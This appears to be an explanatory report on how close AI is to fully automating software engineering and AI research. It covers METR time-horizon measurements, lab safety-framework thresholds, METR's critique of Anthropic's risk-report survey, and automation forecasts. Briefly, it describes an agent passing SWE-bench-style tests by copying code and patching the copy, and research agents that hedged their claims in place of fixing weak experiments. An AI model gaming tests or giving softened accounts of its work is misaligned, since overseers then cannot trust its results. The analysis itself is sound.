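In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, the host, Daniel Filan, points out that the measure can understate an AI's ability relative to people, because METR takes its human times only from those who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a type of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds at these tasks 30 percent of the time would have a 50 percent horizon of less than an hour, even though it does better than almost everyone. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees but says that in practice only a few of METR's testers failed.

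A bigger difficulty is deciding how long a horizon would amount to full automation. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model on the project's blog, one reader suggested that a month at 80 percent might be enough. Lifland's estimate was 125 years, which is 1,500 times as long, or more than ten doublings. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

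The reader objects that a programmer might do about ten years of actual software engineering in a career, so a model that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Lifland's high figure makes more sense given his view of how horizons grow. He told AXRP that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because a model that can plan and correct itself for a century of work has little left to learn. If he is right, horizons will eventually grow so fast that the exact requirement will hardly matter, but if growth stays steady, the requirement will matter a great deal. Kwa finds that changing this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle it.

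Another reader of the blog argues that METR's basic harness understates what agents can do, because a better one could split a large job into pieces and check each piece. The AI Futures Project replies that METR has since tried other harnesses, including Claude Code, and is more confident in its results, but that lowering the requirement somewhat would still be reasonable.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

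The leading labs have written policies that specify which AI capabilities require stronger safeguards. These policies cover several dangers, including biological weapons. Coding falls under the thresholds for AI research, of which it is only one part.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research and development. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that could replace them for $4 billion would count, but AI that needed $6 billion would not. Automating all coding would not be enough if the company still needed its research scientists, though Anthropic could cross the threshold while still needing engineers to run its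 customer billing.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes more than doubling the pace of work on algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 9. Fitting two such years into one would bring a gain of 81. If AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms while computing power grows as before, the combined gain is only 3 × 9, or 27, which amounts to a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 through algorithms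 alone, the lab would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it clarified the wording in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier.

Anthropic's threshold for replacing human researchers used to be lower. Under the policy it adopted in October 2024, a model would cross the threshold by fully automating the work of one entry-level researcher who worked remotely (Anthropic, 2024). As an early warning, the company tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

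Crossing the current threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's plans for that stage include ambitious security projects, an outside review of its risk reports, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. The policy requires a full outside review if Anthropic leaves important safety information out of the public report. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

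The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level if its effect, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of that would be a superhuman research agent, or several months in which the company produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework calls for tighter security at the High level, and for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

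Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, likewise separates acceleration from automation. One level covers AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with past rates. A higher level covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against model theft, and the higher level calls for more.

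As of November 2026, Anthropic had not said that its threshold had been crossed. In February, it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report showed how subjective those judgments were. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. This argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests.

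METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds serious weaknesses in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have had to choose that option, and the result would have looked like a unanimous no.

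The wording may also have nudged people toward low answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and placed the question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially answered something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thinks this could have added pressure, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

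METR's most important objection for defining automation is that research could speed up dramatically before AI automates all of it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Showing that Opus 4.6 can't replace researchers doesn't rule out such a speedup. Anthropic's policy has a separate test for acceleration, but the argument METR reviewed relied on the absence of full automation.

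METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, let them answer with any percentage, use neutral wording and track more direct signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time. METR had access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions.

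According to METR, Anthropic's response was limited. METR expected the company to correct its account of the unanswered question, and METR dropped that criticism from an updated version of the review but kept the wider criticisms of the survey.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, did look at acceleration. The company saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), adds that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly but not fast enough to meet Anthropic's definition of doubling. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk at "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a less confident verdict than before, since models had maxed out the company's best task-based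 tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Choosing a definition

The share of code written by AI helps estimate how much such code a company has to check and maintain. Time horizon is better for comparing models, as long as it is measured at a success rate that suits the use. A 50 percent rate may be enough for a prototype, but not for changes to customers' accounts that nobody will check.

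Acceleration is a better trigger for stronger safeguards than full automation. A lab could double its pace while still employing all its engineers, so safeguards introduced only at full automation might come too late. The Automated Coder is a reasonable milestone for forecasting when AI will become more valuable to a lab than its engineers, but reaching it wouldn't show that the lab could do without them.

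For questions about human oversight, full automation of coding is best defined as the point at which a company could remove all its human software engineers and lose little. Neither the bookkeeping firm nor the lab that would lose 60 percent of its output has reached this point. It is hard to observe from outside, but it matters because the company would then have little commercial reason to employ people who understand its code. Any who remained would be there because the company, its customers or the law insisted on it.

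## How close are today's coding agents?

No leading lab has tried working without its software engineers, so the evidence is indirect. Agents look most capable on tests, where by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about a work week. Inside OpenAI in October, agents working alone finished only about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Much of the disagreement about when AI will fully automate coding is about which of these results to extrapolate.

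### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench scores a model's bug fixes by running each project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores on it rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Progress was even faster on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models scored about 20 percent in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

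Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated, and it no longer separates good models from better ones. Scores often level off below 100 percent because some of the tasks are ambiguous or impossible. If 5 percent of the tasks are faulty, a model that scores 94 percent has almost nothing left to solve, and another that scores 96 percent may have guessed what a faulty test would accept.

SWE-bench also covers only two of the eight points between a ticket and a live service, writing and testing. Someone else has found and described the bug, and nobody has to maintain the fix. At the bookkeeping service, an agent could pass every test by copying the export code into a second file and repairing the copy. The button would work and the fix would count as a complete success on the benchmark, but a reviewer would probably send it back because engineers would have to make every later change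 to exports twice. The projects are also public, so some of the original fixes may be in a model's training data.

In another test, which has no maximum score, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic points out that these speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone. The task also has a goal that can be stated in one sentence and is scored by running time, and reinforcement learning is best suited to this kind of work.

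### Time horizons

On November 20, METR published its latest results, which cover an updated set of tasks, some far longer than any in the old suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's main figures use a 50 percent success rate, so Astra probably still fails about half the tasks of that length. At that rate of doubling, task length grows tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would finish ten-week tasks by late 2027, again about half the time.

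METR needed longer tasks because few in its old suite were still hard for the best models. In the spring, it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Estimating a 50 percent horizon requires many failures as well as successes. When a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks.

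The estimates were already very uncertain before that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that its staff had often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person, because nobody had been timed doing them.

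Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, even though the models and many of the tasks were the same. The 3.6 months in the November report, about 110 days, comes from yet another set of tasks, so it may not mean that progress has slowed since January.

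The trend is much clearer than any single value. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her January range if the new suite is comparable with the old one.

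METR's new suite also includes tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grading philosophy has little to do with software, but designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI lab. It requires deciding what is worth measuring, much as the last engineer at the bookkeeping service has to decide what the program should do.

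### Who writes the code

Google says AI now generates 75 percent of its new code, which human developers then review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives the earlier figures as 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by the fall of 2025. The October 2024 figure predates Claude Code and its rivals, so it presumably consists mostly of suggestions that programmers accepted as they typed. The three figures may therefore describe quite different ways of working, from completing an engineer's line to writing a whole change from a ticket.

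Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent for May 2026 is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and because the remaining lines include files that ordinary programs generate automatically, so people didn't type all of them. If 82 of every 100 merged lines were attributed to Claude and 8 came from such programs, people would have typed at most 10. Anthropic doesn't explain how it attributes a line that Claude drafts and an engineer rewrites.

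Figures from outside the labs are lower and harder to compare. The *Science* study's 29 percent for Python functions predates most of this year's growth, and GitHub's 40 percent counts pull requests that agents start, many of which people may reject. Neither figure describes a typical bank or insurer, whose code is mostly private. Such firms are probably well behind the labs.

### How often agents succeed on real work

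OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how agents perform on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the November 2026 update. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight.

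Surprisingly, agents did worst at some of the programming, which doesn't fit the idea that coding is solved and only judgment remains. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 69 percent at communication and 58 percent at analysis, but 43 percent at building research infrastructure and only 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models and serves them to users. That software is large and specialized, and it has to be fast as well as correct, which may explain some of the gap.

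OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months had needed an intervention. It used an AI agent to read the session records, estimate how long a person would have taken and judge whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so the published success rates are too high if most of those sessions were unconfirmed failures. A researcher's intervention can also be anything from answering one question about a file name to rescuing the whole project.

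Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI's 35 percent, though on different tasks. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude Code, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. These figures don't show that Claude is twice as good, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and an open-ended problem can be short. The two companies' staff also do different work with different models.

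Anthropic used another Claude model to judge its sessions. Such a judge can take into account whether the user complained and whether the tests passed, but not a fault that turns up in the live service a week later. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers also find that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Progress at either company is also harder to compare from month to month because people change which jobs they give agents. They hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which makes progress look slower, but they also learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which makes it look faster.

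### Why real work gives shorter horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converts the labs' records into time horizons to compare them with METR's. At an 80 percent success rate, he gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusts it for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours.

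A rough calculation from OpenAI's published percentages gives a similar result. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, and fit the same kind of curve that METR uses:

| | 2–4 hour tasks done alone | 4–8 hour tasks done alone | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

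The 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but the 80 percent horizon grows by only about 30 percent in seven months. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the 80 percent horizons are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, the pattern agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict.

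The higher success rate matters more for replacing engineers. An agent that succeeds half the time can save an engineer many hours, but somebody has to find out which attempts failed. If agents mostly get better at long tasks they used to fail, but remain unreliable on short ones, a company's output could rise a great deal while it still needs its engineers.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the codebase might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR counts as four hours could take 24 minutes for the person who would otherwise do it at OpenAI. Naam accepts this but thinks it doesn't explain the whole gap. When he extends METR's trend to current models, he gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

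He blames most of the rest on the tasks in benchmarks, which have to be ones a program can score. This leaves out vague requests and work whose quality shows only later. But the labs' records could also make agents look worse than they are. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind, or because she is watching anyway and giving a hint is quicker than waiting. Neither would prove that the agent would have failed alone.

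The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it stays the same size. If it does, real work would trail the tests by about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. That would delay full automation but otherwise change the forecasts little. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the test results are of little use for predicting when a company could manage without engineers.

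### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts for the Automated Coder several times this year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo gave the milestone even odds of arriving by mid-2028, and Lifland gave it even odds by mid-2030. In August, the project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and changed how it made them. It had relied mainly on time horizon, but nobody could agree on what horizon the Automated Coder would need. The project now gives the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work.

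The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for the Automated Coder at 20.

1. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

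Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, since starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would push the date to the spring of 2030. The doubling time matters just as much, and it rests partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup. The forecasters expect such estimates to be too high, but think the doubling time would still be about right unless the exaggeration was also growing. METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

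The project also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which gave dates similar to those from uplift and time horizon. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have favored their existing views without noticing. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the project's model was too confident. He lowered its 70 percent chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 to 60 percent, and left a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive by January 2035.

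The forecasts moved much further in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such systems would have to write their own code, so the forecast implies that AI will also do most of the software engineering at the labs by then. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

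Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a November 5 METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. From this, they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their full model, restricted to runs that match that speedup, gives a median date of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and one based on staff's reported speedups gives mid-2028.

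All of this depends heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who objects that the report "is missing too much". Even Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, wants far more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues say the result surprised them, since Kokotajlo's version of the model had given it less than a 4 percent chance. They conclude that the model was wrong, although they haven't settled on why, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to examine the estimate more closely.

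In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

Thomas Kwa's forecast is later because he chose cautious assumptions on purpose. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the share of AI research that AI can do, *f*, depends on computing power *C* and the efficiency of AI software *S*:

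f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)ᵛ

Here *E* is the level of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises as AI improves. Going from half to 99 percent automation raises the left side from 1 to 99, so *C* × *S* must grow by a factor of 99 to the power 1/*v*. Kwa takes 1/*v* to be between 1.5 and 4.2, which gives a factor between about 1,000 and about 240 million.

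He also assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold combined. If AI could do half the work in January 2026, the top of his range, and growth stayed at that pace, AI could do 99 percent of it in the autumn of 2028 with the low value of 1/*v* and in mid-2033 with the high one. In Kwa's full model, automation also speeds up the research that makes software more efficient, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and growth in computing power slows after 2029. The model's median date is 2032.

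Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He built the model in about 15 hours in February, before the labs published most of their records. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

One assumption behind the earlier dates is that time horizons will grow at an accelerating rate. Lifland expects this, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many others do too. Kwa's model leaves it out. With acceleration, the forecasters' choice of requirement for the Automated Coder affects the date less. Kokotajlo required a one-year horizon and Lifland required 125 years, which are about 9 and 16 doublings from Mythos Preview's four hours in early 2026. If every doubling takes four months, those horizons are reached in early 2029 and mid-2031. If doubling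 times start at four months and each is 10 percent shorter than the one before, they are reached in the spring and late autumn of 2028, which reduces the gap from more than two years to about eight months.

Anthropic describes a future in which progress instead levels off, either because more data and computing power don't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has shown signs of levelling off. METR likewise saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress at Anthropic, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during its review and says it isn't confident in that conclusion.

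## How much does automated coding speed up AI research?

Most forecasts of full automation now start from how much faster AI makes engineers. A lab's research speeds up by less than its engineers do, because code has to become finished software, the software has to make useful experiments possible, and the experiments have to lead to a better model. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

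### From lines of code to finished software

The number of lines of code that Anthropic merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If an agent writes 400 lines where an engineer would have written 100, the count is four times as high but the customer gets nothing extra.

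Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have lived with the errors, so the estimate doesn't mean it saved four years of work.

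Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a March 2026 survey of 130 people on its research teams. It asked them to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought hard about the biases in such a guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR got lower answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, when it surveyed technical workers.

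Outside the labs, much of the extra code never seems to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would have taken about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). Some of those releases may have been bigger or better. But a team still has to decide what to release, test it and review it, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

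### Why programmers' own estimates are unreliable

The best-known evidence against trusting such surveys is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. It made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

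The tools in the trial are now out of date, because it mostly predates agents that could work alone for long. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more worrying. A developer who thinks a task took 80 percent of the usual time when it took 119 percent has overestimated her speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for different people using much better tools, but it gives some idea of how wrong sincere answers can be.

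METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now appeared to speed developers up instead of slowing them down. Returning developers needed about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it.

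AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out understates how useful it is. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger than its estimate and decided to redesign the experiment. Trials like this get harder to run as the tools improve, which is unfortunate because the main alternative is surveys.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose we did know exactly how much faster coding had become. Amdahl's law, in its full form, gives the effect on the whole job:

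S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster it gets, and *S* is the speedup of the whole. If coding is 40 percent of research work and becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.04, or 64 percent of what it was, and the whole speeds up 1.56 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be about 1.67, the same limit as for the ten-hour ticket.

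Most of the possible gain therefore comes early. Once coding is ten times faster, it takes up only about 6 percent of the remaining time, and a further tenfold improvement would hardly matter. A larger share of automated work makes much more difference:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
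| 80% | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.48 | 6.90 | 20 |

The table is also a check on Anthropic's survey. To speed up a fixed job fourfold, AI must do at least 75 percent of it, even if it does that part instantly. So either Claude was already doing far more than the coding in March, or the researchers overestimated the speedup.

Claude was probably doing more than the coding. Agents at the labs now also run experiments, monitor training and analyze results, each of which raises *p*. If agents could also judge which experiments are worth running, *p* would rise further and the ceiling of 1.67 would no longer apply, because it depends entirely on the assumption that people keep doing the other 60 percent of the work.

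The law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they can do more of whatever has become quicker. A researcher who used to spend a day working out which of ten designs was most promising might now have an agent build all ten. Thomas Kwa's cautious model for METR rules out such substitution, while the AI Futures Project allows a little of it.

### Computing power

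With automated coding, building ten designs instead of one takes little extra engineering time but may require ten times as many chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If researchers are waiting for chips, writing code faster mostly adds to the number of experiments waiting to run.

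Kwa's model puts numbers on this. It treats the pace of software progress as depending on labor raised to one power and computing power raised to another. His assumptions imply a power for labor of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so doubling the labor while keeping the same chips makes progress only 7 to 27 percent faster. Applied to the example above:

1. Coding becomes ten times faster.
2. Research work as a whole becomes 1.56 times faster, because coding is 40 percent of it.
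3. Progress becomes 1.56 to the power 0.1 to 0.35 times as fast, a gain of about 5 to 17 percent.

Kwa calls his numbers educated guesses. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how well labor can substitute for experimental computing power, using changes in their relative prices. They suggest an easier method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

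Under the same formula, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey would make progress 1.15 to 1.62 times as fast. The AI Futures Project calculated in November that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, slightly above the top of that range. For both to be right, the staff would have to be correct about their own speedup, and labor would have to matter at least as much as Kwa allows. Otherwise, either AI is helping in a way that his model leaves out, perhaps by using the same chips more efficiently, or the November figure is too high.

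Labs buy more chips every year, which speeds up progress whether or not agents help. This makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate.

### What the labs' records show

Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday adds up the time of all agents running in parallel, including those started by other agents. Eight agents that each spend an hour on the same bug count as a full workday even if seven of them find nothing, so the figure doesn't mean that each person has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers.

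Use is also very uneven. OpenAI reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of model usage a day, while the median researcher used $600. A few heavy users could account for a large part of the 3.1.

OpenAI has one measure that is closer to research itself, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August it reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The count also doesn't show whether researchers learned anything from the experiments.

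Anthropic published a different kind of measure in September. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 to AL5:

- AL0: AI has no part in the work.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large pieces of a task while a person directs it closely.
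- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution with nobody involved.

By August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

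The rise is too steep to be only an artifact of the ratings, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the roughly 64 percent at AL3 also went twice as fast, the overall speedup would be 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4. An index value of 26 percent is compatible with either speedup, or with a smaller one than both if supervision takes up much of the time saved.

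Anthropic's safety policy sets a harder test, a sustained doubling of progress. By August, the company had handed a quarter of its research work to Claude but had not found such a doubling, roughly as Amdahl's law and a shortage of chips would predict. METR's November estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached a doubling since then.

### Engineering without good research

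Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when agents get a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for GPUs, the chips used for AI. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

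The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven experts the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

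A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, failed in much the same ways, so the problem probably isn't specific to one company's model or harness.

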